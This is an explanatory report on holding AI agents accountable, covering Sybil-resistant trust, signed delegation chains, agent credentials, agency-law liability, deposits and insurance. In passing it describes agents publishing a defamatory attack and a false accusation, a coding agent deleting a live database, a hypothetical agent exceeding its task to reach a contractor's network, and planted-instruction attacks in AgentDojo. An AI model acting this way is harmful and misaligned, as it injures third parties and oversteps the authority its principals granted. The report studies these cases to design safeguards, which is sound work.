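Advogato, a site for free-software developers that Raph Levien started in 1999, used this idea to decide whom to trust. Members certified one another, and trust flowed from a few seeds through those certificates. Each accepted identity used up one unit of trust, so Sybils behind a narrow attack edge had to compete for the few units that came through.

SumUp applies the same principle to votes, such as those that decide which links a news site shows first. It sends out a limited amount of capacity from a trusted starting point and counts only the votes that this capacity reaches. Yu reports that when only a small share of members vote, SumUp limits false votes to about one per attack edge, compared with SybilLimit's order of log n. Such a scheme can do little better, since anyone who fools one honest person into a link can cast at least one vote.

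### Why somebody has to choose the seeds

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except those that rank everybody equally. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the identities changes nothing, and Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their standing by creating Sybils. A platform that wants a score to resist Sybils and still distinguish between identities therefore needs privileged seeds, though it might prefer to avoid them, since whoever picks them has power over everyone else.

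The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose Mallory ranks below Ana. Mallory creates a Sybil counterpart for every member and links the counterparts in exactly the pattern of the real network. Ana and her counterpart now hold the same position in two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. Mallory controls the counterpart and has therefore raised one of his identities to Ana's rank without any honest person's agreement.

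A seed distinguishes the two halves, because trust starts in one and cannot reach the other. Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from a chosen starting point are Sybil-proof. That starting point can be a platform's seeds or each member's own position, as in SybilGuard. Using a platform's seeds brings back a small version of Douceur's central authority, because somebody has to check the seed accounts. At Tuenti, that means checking a hundred accounts, which is far easier than checking 11 million.

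Even with good seeds, designers must decide how far trust should spread by recommendation. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies networks whose members do work for one another, such as sharing files, and where nobody can verify who did what. Suppose Ben does ten hours of work for Ana, then reports that three other people each did ten hours for him. If Ana then trusts all three, Ben can invent them. He can invent thirty more and have each ask Ana for work, without doing any work beyond his first ten hours.

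Seuken and Parkes prove that this weakness affects any scoring method that extends trust to an unlimited number of recommended people, treats identities alike, ignores those with no links and never rewards false reports. They then construct a method in which Ben's recommendations use up the trust he has earned, so he can still gain a little by inventing somebody, but not forever. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later showed in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that the original impossibility result doesn't hold under a stricter definition of what an attacker gains, and set out requirements for resisting such attacks.

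Ana can launch agents A1, A2 and A3 as easily as Ben can invent friends, so the same problem applies to agents. If a platform gives each agent Ana's full standing, she can multiply that standing by launching more of them. It would be safer for Ana and her agents to share one allowance, so that whatever A2 uses is no longer available to A1 or Ana.

### Payments as links

An agent has no colleagues or relatives, but it may have a record of payments. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such records can replace friendships. They did the research at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC. Their data covered 66 million payments made over 157 days, from March to August 2026, through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

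Suppose Ana's agent A needs a translation service it has never used. Anduin starts with the providers A has already paid, finds other buyers who paid them too, and looks at where else those buyers spent money:

A → known provider → fellow buyer → new provider

The amount paid sets each link's capacity. An attacker can open thousands of wallets and send money between them for little more than transaction fees. But to get onto a path from A, those wallets must pay providers that A already uses, and the attacker does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's own service can never score higher than the amount spent this way, regardless of the number of wallets.

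Plain maximum flow ranked providers poorly, because a buyer's own small payments often limited the flow and many providers tied for first place. The best-performing version raises the capacity of those links when several fellow buyers have paid the same new provider. For example, buyer A has paid a known provider $4. One fellow buyer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the new one, and another has paid $1 to each. The new provider scores 4 under plain maximum flow and 8 under the adjusted version.

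Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider they had not used before. Each buyer had about 381 candidates on average. The widened version ranked the buyer's actual choice first for 22.8% of them, nearly the same as the 23.2% for collaborative filtering, which here counts how many fellow buyers have paid each provider. But an attacker would have to spend $8,259, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent, to put a fake service first for all 813 in the widened version. The same attack would cost $358 under collaborative filtering.

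The advantage is smaller for less ambitious attacks. Getting into every buyer's top five would cost $1,661, about 12 times as much as under collaborative filtering. Ranking first for only the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291. None of these sums would deter a determined fraudster. But the cost of an attack depends on real spending, so it should rise if the market grows, whereas wallets will stay cheap.

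The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers a buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's service. A provider that serves customers well for three months and then starts cheating breaks both assumptions. The attacker's payments to honest providers also buy real services, so an attacker who needs those services anyway loses less than calculated.

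Anduin cannot rate anything for a buyer with no payment history. It also cannot rate a new provider until another buyer has paid that provider. It treats each wallet as one buyer, even when several agents share it. If A1, A2 and A3 all pay from Ana's wallet, Anduin merges their payment histories.

### What a high score establishes

A high score means that an identity is well connected to the chosen starting point. In SybilRank, the identity receives a lot of trust from the seeds relative to its number of links. In Anduin, buyers who share some of a customer's providers have also paid the provider being scored. Either is some evidence that the identity is not one of thousands that somebody created overnight.

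A score does not show who controls an identity, so Shambaugh could not have used one to find out whom to contact. An identity that loses its links loses its standing, and its owner must get new links to return under another name. That makes whitewashing harder, but nobody has to compensate the victim, and the people who supplied the original links usually lose nothing.

Some networks do penalize people for linking to spammers. Yu describes Ostra, a system for limiting spam that requires a path of links between the sender and the recipient of a message. Each link has a quota, and if the recipient marks the message as spam, every link on the path loses part of its quota. Once the quotas on the attack edges run out, Sybils can send nothing more to honest people. Someone who accepted a link from a spammer can also lose some of their own ability to send messages.

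In a credit network, a link is a promise to pay. If Riverside has a link to Ana, it pays for the work she receives from others and trusts her to repay it later. Seuken and Parkes explain that this makes credit networks Sybil-proof, because anyone who vouches for their own Sybil has to pay its debts. Of all these designs, credit networks come closest to making a sponsor answer for someone else's conduct. But they only cover debts between members for agreed work. If A2 falsely accuses a stranger, that person has no link to anyone in the network and has sold nothing to it, so there is no debt for Riverside to pay.

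## Signed delegation from a verified person or organization

Supporters of signed delegation want a trusted body to verify Riverside's identity once. Every agent that works for Riverside would then have to carry proof of who authorized it and what it may do. These supporters consider invitations and trust scores unsuitable for agents because both depend on what people know or think of one another.

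A2 exists for only two minutes, so it can't build a reputation. A platform that relies on reputation has to treat A2 as unknown or judge it by Ana's reputation. Under signed delegation, A2 needs only a signed statement from A, which has one from Ana, who has one from Riverside. A website that has never dealt with any of these parties can check all three statements almost instantly.

A signed statement also records who gave the authority and what it covers, whereas the Lobsters moderator had to guess how two linked accounts were related. The consequences can therefore fall on whoever authorized an act, not on a friend who once vouched for them. A small firm that knows nobody on a platform can take part from its first day. The limits in a signed statement also apply before any harm occurs, while a sponsor faces consequences only afterwards.

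Signed delegation can naturally start with companies, because official registries already record them and can supply part of the central authority that Douceur thought necessary. Kech (2026) argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that the law mostly settles who is responsible for an agent's acts, but the proof is missing. Kech heads the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies and other organizations. Kech thinks an agent should carry machine-readable proof of which organization it acts for, what authority it has been given and the limits of that authority.

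### A chain from Riverside to A2

A delegation chain is a series of signed statements, each passing some authority from one party to the next. Each signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Suppose Riverside is preparing for a trade fair and lets Ana buy advertising and post notices on its behalf. Ana launches agent A to do this on three websites, and agent A starts subagent A2 to post a notice on one of them.

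| Signer | Holder | Permitted acts | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | Ana | Buy advertising and post notices on any website | $5,000 | End of the month |
| Ana | A | Buy advertising and post notices on three named websites | $500 | Friday, 6:00 p.m. |
| A | A2 | Post one notice on one of those websites | $20 | Today, 10:15 a.m. |

Each statement contains the holder's public key. Ana signs A's statement with the key that Riverside named, and A signs A2's statement with the key that Ana named. Nobody can pass on more authority than they have:

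acts(A2) ⊆ acts(A) ⊆ acts(Ana)

limit(A2) ≤ limit(A) ≤ limit(Ana)

expiry(A2) ≤ expiry(A) ≤ expiry(Ana)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. When A2 arrives at the website at 10:05, it presents all three statements and asks to post a notice. The website then makes these checks:

1. It asks a registry it trusts whether the key on the first statement belongs to Riverside.
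2. It checks that the holder named in each statement signed the next one.
3. It compares the acts, limits and expiry times to make sure that no step added authority.
4. It confirms that no statement has expired and that nobody has withdrawn one early.
5. It sends A2 a random number to sign. Only the holder of A2's private key can do this, so a thief who has copied the statements fails here.
6. It checks that A2's statement covers the request.

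The website needs to trust only the registry. If it stores the chain with the notice, it can later tell a victim that the notice came from A2, acting for Riverside through A and Ana. But if A2 posts a false accusation instead of the notice, all six checks may still succeed, because they cover where and when A2 may post but not whether the post is true.

The rule against adding authority is harder to enforce between companies than this example suggests. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It explains that ordinary access tokens carry a fixed list of permissions. When one party passes authority to another, often only the issuing company's policy stops the list from growing. An outside website cannot verify that the company followed its policy, and may have no prior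 agreement with the company.

Several recent systems build the rule into the credential. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe some that use macaroons, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove any. Zhou and Zhang also warn that permission for one step does not cover the next. For example, A's permission to read Riverside's customer list does not allow A2 to send the list to an outside translation service.

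### Adding agents to ordinary logins

Much of the recent work starts from *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which proposes adapting two systems that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to their account at another, as when a calendar service reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect lets a service confirm who a user is through an identity provider, as with a "Log in with Google" button.

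In their design, Ana logs in to an identity provider and receives an ID token, as in any other login. She registers A with the same provider, which gives A its own token. That token can list what kind of software A is and what it cannot do. Ana then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what A may do, when the permission ends and where a service can check whether Ana has withdrawn it. A service that trusts the provider can verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and whether the request is within the agent's authority.

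Deciding what to write in the delegation token is harder than signing it. A user might want to say, in ordinary language, that an agent can use everything about one project except the financial folders. South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn this into formal rules for the user to review. They recommend limiting which files, accounts and tools the agent can use, because a computer can enforce such limits exactly, whereas a task like "draft a financial report" has no clear boundary. Even if somebody tricks the agent, it can't open a folder outside its permissions. They leave testing of the translation step to later work. This is a significant gap because users who see too many approval requests tend to accept them without reading.

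The design also does not specify how carefully Ana's identity must be checked. South and colleagues would allow links to an email account, an account at her employer or a stronger digital identity. An email address might have given Shambaugh somewhere to send a complaint, but the operator could have registered it under a false name. An individual acting alone would need a better check, such as an official ID or a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person without revealing their identity.

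### Credentials for companies

GLEIF would start the chain with an organization. Its Legal Entity Identifier, or LEI, is a code that banks and regulators use to identify organizations, and Kech says more than 3.4 million have one. A digital version, the verifiable LEI, lets a computer check an organization's identity. According to the IETF's *AGTP-LEI* (2026), GLEIF accredits issuers, the issuers give credentials to organizations, and further credentials cover the people who hold roles in those organizations.

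GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes another layer, the Agent Mandate Credential. A company's chief financial officer could use one to let an agent exchange currencies up to a set amount and until a set date. When the agent finds a good time to make an exchange, it sends the payment provider its instruction and the chain of credentials leading back through the officer to the company. The provider verifies the chain and checks that the officer has not withdrawn the mandate and that the payment is within the mandate's terms. The provider then makes the payment with its own account credentials, which the agent never sees.

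In the running example, Riverside would hold a verifiable LEI, Ana would hold a role credential, and A would hold a mandate. GLEIF has not decided whether A could pass part of its mandate to A2 or whether A2 would need a separate one.

Subagents can also exceed a spending limit together. If A has $500, it could let A1, A2 and A3 spend $200 each. Every statement respects A's limit, but the three can spend $600 in total, and a shop that sees only A2's chain cannot detect this. GLEIF therefore separates the terms of a mandate, which the officer fixes when signing it, from its current state, which includes how much of the limit the agent has used. With a bank card, somebody checks the available funds at each purchase, but agents that pay through several services may have no single intermediary to do this. GLEIF lists five candidates for running such checks, including the customer's bank, the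 payment network and the company itself, but does not choose one.

The mandate credential is still a proposal, and GLEIF has not defined its format. Payment providers also have no standard way to receive the chain, and the model cannot scale without one, according to the paper. GLEIF has a stake in the proposal, which would extend a system it runs.

Such credentials would help most with principals that are willing to be identified. If the Philadelphia police form had accepted a credential and Claude had supplied one, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic that night instead of waiting 81 days. But a tip line has good reason to accept anonymous messages from frightened witnesses. The operator of MJ Rathbun probably would not have used a credential, so the agent could still have published its attack on Shambaugh unless the service hosting its blog had required one.

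### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 law paper by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, opens with an imaginary case from 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

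Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for tying each of an AI agent's acts to a human principal, which is what a delegation chain is meant to do. "Thick identity" means telling the agents themselves apart, as lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity essential but insufficient, partly because a known principal may be abroad, dead, hard to find or unable to pay.

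More fundamentally, they argue that even a careful principal cannot foresee everything an agent will do, and that watching every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They imagine a legal system in which only Walmart could be held liable for a murder committed by one of its employees. The employee knows about the plan and can choose not to carry it out, so the law needs to deter the employee too. They think AI agents likewise choose their own means and pursue goals that nobody fully controls, so the law should be able to take away resources that an agent needs for its goals.

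A penalty of this kind has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Nobody can tell them apart, and Anna gets blamed for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. Copies of an agent that share a goal resemble the twins in the second case, so the law would have to treat them as one.

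One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property and be sued, and the law would recognize an act as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. A managing agent could give other agents limited permission to use that certificate. A company could lose its money and computing power over a harmful act, so agents that needed those resources would have reason to supervise the others, and companies that chose their agents badly would tend to go broke.

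Arbel and colleagues are right that careful principals will sometimes be surprised, but this doesn't show that the law must punish agents. An owner who has to pay even for unforeseen harm still has reason to choose a safer agent or give it less authority. It is also uncertain whether penalties would deter agents. In Arbel and colleagues' interactive simulation, language models change their behavior as the legal incentives change. This is some evidence that models take account of penalties they know about, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that has pursued an unintended goal for weeks. The A-corp does have one clear advantage over penalizing a single agent, which is that the company's assets would remain within reach even if Ana deleted A and launched a copy.

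In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) try to verify both the agent and its principal. They worry that somebody could register an agent, build up its reputation and then secretly replace the model that runs it. An ordinary delegation chain would not reveal the change, because the new model could use the old one's keys. Their framework records a fingerprint of the original model, a short code calculated from its contents, and compares the agent's later behavior with what that model should produce. A separate layer ties the agent's authority to a human owner for a limited time.

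This is narrower than thick identity, since two agents can run the same model and have different goals. The framework also relies on existing ways of identifying people, from ordinary logins to identifiers people create for themselves. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at will. Their ownership layer can show that one identifier controls many agents, but whether anyone can find the person behind it depends on who checked the identifier. GLEIF proposes a more modest approach that concentrates on who controls an agent and what it may do, because the agent itself is a changing mixture of models, tools and subagents.

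### Where standards stand at the end of 2026

Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF 127 meeting in November 2026. Participants discussed whether an OAuth identifier should stand for a piece of software or for one running copy of it. This matters for subagents because A1, A2 and A3 may all run the same program while doing different jobs.

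The November meeting also included a session on a proposal called AUDIT. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which lets people test interest in a topic before a standard exists. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested such a session in May, with the aim of forming a working group. The IETF declined that request on July 6, according to its history of the *AUDIT* request (2026). The working group would define a common format for audit records and a way to pass information about an action from one service to the next, building on OAuth and other existing protocols. Investigators could then establish who started an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. The goal of a related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is to reconstruct the full path from the user's intent to the final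 act.

Flanagan cautions that a service may need to know that an agent has authority but not who gave it. This is compatible with accountability as long as somebody else, such as the identity provider, can identify the principal when harm occurs.

Scientists, AI developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents. They want each agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that list what it may do, expire after a set time and cannot be handed to another agent. A could presumably still sign a new, narrower statement for A2 but could not lend A2 its own credential. The principle has broad support but is guidance, and companies already implement it differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, signs its web requests so that a site can tell them from an impersonator's. The signature identifies OpenAI's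 software but not the customer using it.

PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for "a common identity system" that would cover agents. Cossa said that agencies did not yet have a unified system, and that his office planned to start testing tools in the fall. He was concerned about what agents can reach inside government networks, so such a system would not by itself help a member of the public trace an agent on the open web.

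### When the verified principal is an empty company

Suppose Mallory registers a company called Lakeview for $500. It has no staff and almost no money, but it legally exists, so it obtains a valid credential and signs the delegation for Mallory's agent. The agent then defrauds a customer of $50,000. The customer traces the agent to Lakeview within minutes but can't recover the money, because Mallory has already moved it. Mallory then abandons Lakeview and registers another company.

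Every signature was genuine, but only one of the three conditions for accountability, tracing, was met. Verification raised the price of a new name from nothing to $500, but a single fraud brought in $50,000.

Arbel and colleagues anticipate this kind of evasion and compare it to people hiding behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. They would require identifiable humans to own every A-corp, so that Mallory could be traced through Lakeview. They accept that some companies might move to countries with lax rules, but think governments could enforce the requirement by controlling access to markets and computing power. That could work for companies that need American customers or large data centers, but it would be less effective against a fraudster who runs a small model at home. Even an identified owner may have no money or live beyond the reach of the victim's courts.

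GLEIF's credentials would provide two more leads: the name of the officer who signed for the agent, and the LEI system's records of which organizations own others, which could expose a group of related shell companies. But Mallory could pay someone else to act as the officer, and the ownership records can end at another company without naming a human owner, because the LEI identifies organizations.

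Besides checking the signature, a platform could reject companies that are only a week old, give new ones low spending limits, or require money up front, such as the collateral tied to an agent's actions that Ramil and colleagues suggest. Any of these would make a series of shell companies less profitable. But age requirements and low spending limits also bring back the poor treatment of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick described, because an honest company in its first week looks much like Lakeview.

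These replies only partly solve the problem, because verification alone cannot ensure that the company at the start of the chain has anything to lose. Verification still gives a victim more leads than MJ Rathbun's anonymous account did, because a company leaves registration records and somebody had to sign for it.

### A sponsor for the company at the root

An invite tree could help here if it were used to admit companies, while the delegation chain covered their agents. An existing member would have to sponsor Riverside before a platform accepted chains that begin with the firm. Northgate, a supplier that has worked with Riverside for six years, would know whether it has real staff, pays its bills and is likely to exist next year. If Riverside turned out to be a shell company, Northgate could lose its right to sponsor others, or part of its own standing.

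GLEIF's system already looks somewhat like such a tree, with GLEIF at the top, accredited issuers below it and companies below them. But an issuer's credential attests to a company's identity, whereas Northgate would be staking something on the company's good faith.

Mallory would then need a willing sponsor for every new shell as well as the $500. If the same member had sponsored both Lakeview and Hillview, a moderator could quickly find the connection, as happened at Lobsters.

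Northgate's responsibility should be narrow, because it vouched that Riverside was a genuine business and could not have foreseen or prevented A2's false accusation. Riverside should answer for the accusation, since the chain begins with its signature. This arrangement also avoids the problem with treating agents as invitees, because the tree grows only when a new company joins, however many agents each company runs. Mallory could still spend a year building one respectable firm and use it to sponsor the rest, so the platform would have to limit how many companies each sponsor can bring in.

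## Legal liability, deposits and insurance

Lakeview's customer knew within minutes which company to blame but still lost $50,000. Supporters of liability conclude from cases like this that accountability means someone pays, and that identifying the principal matters only if it leads to compensation or to a court that can obtain it.

One argument for this view is that a victim needs compensation, which a verified name does not provide. A shop that loses its customer records, for example, needs money to restore them. Another argument is that having to pay gives a principal a reason to test, restrict and supervise an agent, and no court has to decide first what the agent intended. If a neutral party already holds the money, the victim can collect it without learning whose it was.

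In many trades where mistakes are expensive, everyone knows in advance who bears the loss. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that builders post performance bonds, doctors and lawyers carry liability insurance, and online sellers often wait for their money until the goods arrive. Customers of AI agents have much less protection. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. When a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, the customer's refund depended on the chief executive's goodwill.

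### Agency law and subagents

Courts have long had to decide who is liable when one person acts for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is the most authoritative summary of the rules in the United States. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how far these rules can serve as a guide for AI.

Under the Restatement, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal. Agents generally may not delegate their work, but Kolt describes two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal's words or actions give it good reason to believe the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and must protect the principal's interests.

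Suppose Riverside hires an advertising agency, knowing that it uses freelancers, and the agency hires a copywriter. The agency owes Riverside loyalty and careful work, must follow Riverside's lawful instructions, and is responsible to Riverside for what the copywriter does. If the copywriter libels a competitor, Riverside may have to pay the competitor if it authorized or later approved the statement, or if it was careless in choosing or supervising the people who worked for it. Carelessness makes Riverside liable only for harm it could have foreseen.

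The analogy fails when A replaces the agency and A2 replaces the copywriter. Under the Restatement, only a person or organization that can hold rights and obligations can be an agent. The agency could compensate Riverside for the copywriter's mistakes, but A has no money of its own and nobody can sue it. Fining A would also be pointless unless it cared about money. Developers could train it to care, but then its interests might compete with Ana's. Kolt also notes that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which better incentives would not fix.

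A more serious problem is that an operator who never checks on an agent could be in a better legal position than a careful one. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a principal who exercises less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for it. The foreseeability rule could also provide an excuse, since Riverside might argue that nobody could have predicted A2's false accusation. Kolt doubts that this rule suits such unpredictable software and suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

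That works fairly well for Riverside, which could have limited what A2 published and can probably pay. It works less well for MJ Rathbun, whose operator was in the best position to prevent the attack on Shambaugh but may have had little money. The companies that supplied the models could certainly pay, but each saw only part of what the agent was doing. If courts made those companies pay for all the harm, customers would in effect be buying insurance through higher prices, and careless operators would pay no more than careful ones.

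### Liability firebreaks

Chains of agents can be much longer than the one from Ana to A2. In ordinary subcontracting, a client holds the contractor liable for a subcontractor's mistake, and the contractor then tries to recover the money from the subcontractor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes the same rule for agents, so that none could escape liability by blaming the next one down.

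A user can't reasonably check the work of a subagent five steps away, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody will end up accountable for it. They propose liability firebreaks, which are points in the delegation chain that a contract sets in advance. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

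Suppose there is a firebreak at the point where A would start A2 to publish a notice. A cannot pay for anything, so its acceptance of liability matters only if a person, company or insurer would cover the losses. If an outside company supplies A as a service, that company could accept liability, and Riverside could recover the cost of A2's mistakes from it. If Riverside runs A itself, the first option, accepting liability, would mean Riverside insuring itself, so only the second option would change anything. A would stop and send Ana its plan for A2, which she could approve, narrow or refuse.

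This pause would catch the false accusation only if Ana saw the text. If she approved only "post a notice", A2 could still publish the accusation. Frequent requests would also lead people to approve them unread again, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a human with little control may be there only to take the blame. They recommend stricter firebreaks for acts that nobody can undo. A could therefore start A2 on a draft without pausing, but would have to pause before A2 published it.

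Firebreaks protect Ana and Riverside better than they protect the stranger whom A2 accuses. The stranger has no contract with anyone in the chain and would still have to find a defendant and sue.

### From promise to payout

A deposit can spare a victim the lawsuit, because the money is available before anything goes wrong. The system that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built, called verifiable agent insurance, is for claims against an agent's provider, the company that runs it. With some illustrative amounts, it works like this:

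1. The provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as "A will post only on these three websites", and sets a payout of $100 for breaking it.
2. It locks a reserve of $1,000 in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money only under fixed rules. The provider cannot change the promise afterwards.
3. Software around the agent records a trace, which lists each outside tool the agent used, what it asked the tool to do and what came back. After every entry, the software signs a short code calculated from the trace so far and sends it to the user. The provider keeps the trace, but any later change to it would no longer match the codes.
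4. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts down a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The smart contract sets $100 aside.
5. The provider has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, which compares it with the codes, checks it against the promise and gives a verdict. If the trace is missing or altered, the provider loses.
6. If the user wins, the smart contract pays out the $100 and returns the bond. Otherwise the $100 goes back into the reserve and the provider receives the bond.

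The reserve in this example covers ten successful claims. After that, claimants have to wait until somebody adds money.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested how well such promises detect violations in three standard sets of tasks. They first used the agents' ordinary records. For two of the sets, they then changed the software around the agents to keep fuller records, for example by storing a user's permission as a separate entry.

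| Tasks | Runs with a violation | Detected, ordinary records | Detected, fuller records | False alarms, fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agents under attack from planted instructions) | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not changed | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

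With ordinary records, there were 20 false alarms, or 6.7%. The overall detection rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, where the promises could be very specific. One forbade messages containing the exact phishing link used in the attack, which a real provider would seldom know beforehand. The customer service results are probably a better guide to everyday work, and they show how much depends on record-keeping. Poor records also caused most of the false alarms. One user typed in his wife's email address and asked an agent to send her hotel details, but the system flagged the email because she was not on its list of approved recipients.

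The system costs less than one cent per session in blockchain fees, but it covers only promises that a program can check. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues list the attack on Shambaugh as a case it can't handle, because deciding whether a post is defamatory takes judgment. A provider could instead promise that its agent will publish nothing without human approval, which a program could check. But if the agent broke that promise, the payout would go to the claimant registered for that session, normally the user, so Shambaugh would get nothing.

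If A passes a job to a subagent, A2, that runs without the recording software, the verifier also has no record of what A2 did. A provider that knows how to make its own agent break a promise can cheat too, by posing as a user and emptying the reserve before real customers claim. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that this works only once, because everyone can then see that the reserve is empty, but once would be enough for someone like Mallory.

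### A deposit of $1,000 against a loss of $50,000

Suppose a platform had required a $1,000 deposit from Lakeview before its agent defrauded the customer of $50,000.

Paid from the deposit: min($50,000, $1,000) = $1,000

Still unpaid: $50,000 − $1,000 = $49,000

The customer recovers 2% of the loss. A court could order Lakeview to pay the rest, but the company has no assets. Mallory loses the deposit and the $500 spent on registering Lakeview, and is still $48,500 ahead.

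To deter this fraud, the deposit would have to exceed the $50,000 Mallory gains from it, and by a wide margin if some frauds go unnoticed. If victims detected only half of them, Mallory would expect to lose only half the deposit per fraud, so the deposit would have to be over $100,000. Few small firms could lock up that much money to run one agent.

A limit on each claim can keep payments to individual victims small even when the deposit is large. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a sample contract for an agent that updates databases, with a $10,000 bond and a limit of $1,000 per claim. The bond can pay about ten victims the full limit at once, but someone who loses $50,000 still gets at most $1,000. In the paper's simulation, a bond of this relative size covered eight simultaneous failures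 but fell short at 16. Simultaneous failures are a particular concern for agents, since thousands of copies of one model may share a flaw.

In another simulation, their system cut uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8%, compared with permission checks and automatic repairs alone. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of the reduction, and the other 1,332 came from allowing fewer harmful actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues also exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably set a limit on such harm in advance. A2's false accusation would therefore not qualify.

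Insurance can cover large losses without requiring every firm to deposit the full amount. Suppose one firm in 1,000 causes a $50,000 loss each year. Full deposits from all 1,000 firms would tie up $50 million. The average yearly loss is $50 per firm, so an insurer could charge each firm that amount plus its own costs and profit. Hua, Peng and colleagues propose a scheme in which an insurer can combine premiums with deposits. In their example, a user who wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars pays a 20-cent premium, and the agent's provider puts up $1 as collateral. If the exchange goes wrong, the insurer pays for the loss up to an agreed limit.

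An insurer would want to know a lot about Lakeview before promising to cover $50,000, and would probably refuse. A platform that accepted only insured agents could then keep Lakeview out without investigating it. But honest new firms might also struggle to get insurance because they have no record. Insurance also requires the identity check that an anonymous deposit avoids, although the insurer can keep the name private unless a court asks for it.

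### Deposits without names

Small deposits are better at deterring the mass creation of identities than at compensating for harm. Suppose a platform requires a $100 deposit for each account and returns it after six months of good behavior. One account ties up only $100, but an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts needs $1 million and can lose all of it. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's name. Unlike Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, the deposit is returned to honest members, but it still shuts out people who can't spare $100.

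Such a deposit deters an attacker only if the platform catches a fair number of bad accounts. Otherwise the attacker loses only the use of the money. At 5% interest, tying up $1 million for six months costs $25,000, or $2.50 per account. The platform also has to delay withdrawals, or an attacker could take the $100 out right after misbehaving and reuse it for one account after another. In verifiable agent insurance, a provider that withdraws a promise must wait 30 days before recovering the reserve, and longer if a claim is still open.

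Separate deposits make sense if A1, A2 and A3 each open an account of their own. If they all work through Ana's account, one deposit can cover them, but it then has to pay for the mistakes of all three.

### Agents with no living or identifiable principal

So far there has been someone to sue, even if they had no money. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. An owner could also be alive but hidden behind anonymous companies or a decentralized network.

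Leibo and colleagues think that requiring a human or corporate sponsor for every agent is not enough, because the sponsor can die or disappear. Even a sponsor who is still around may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

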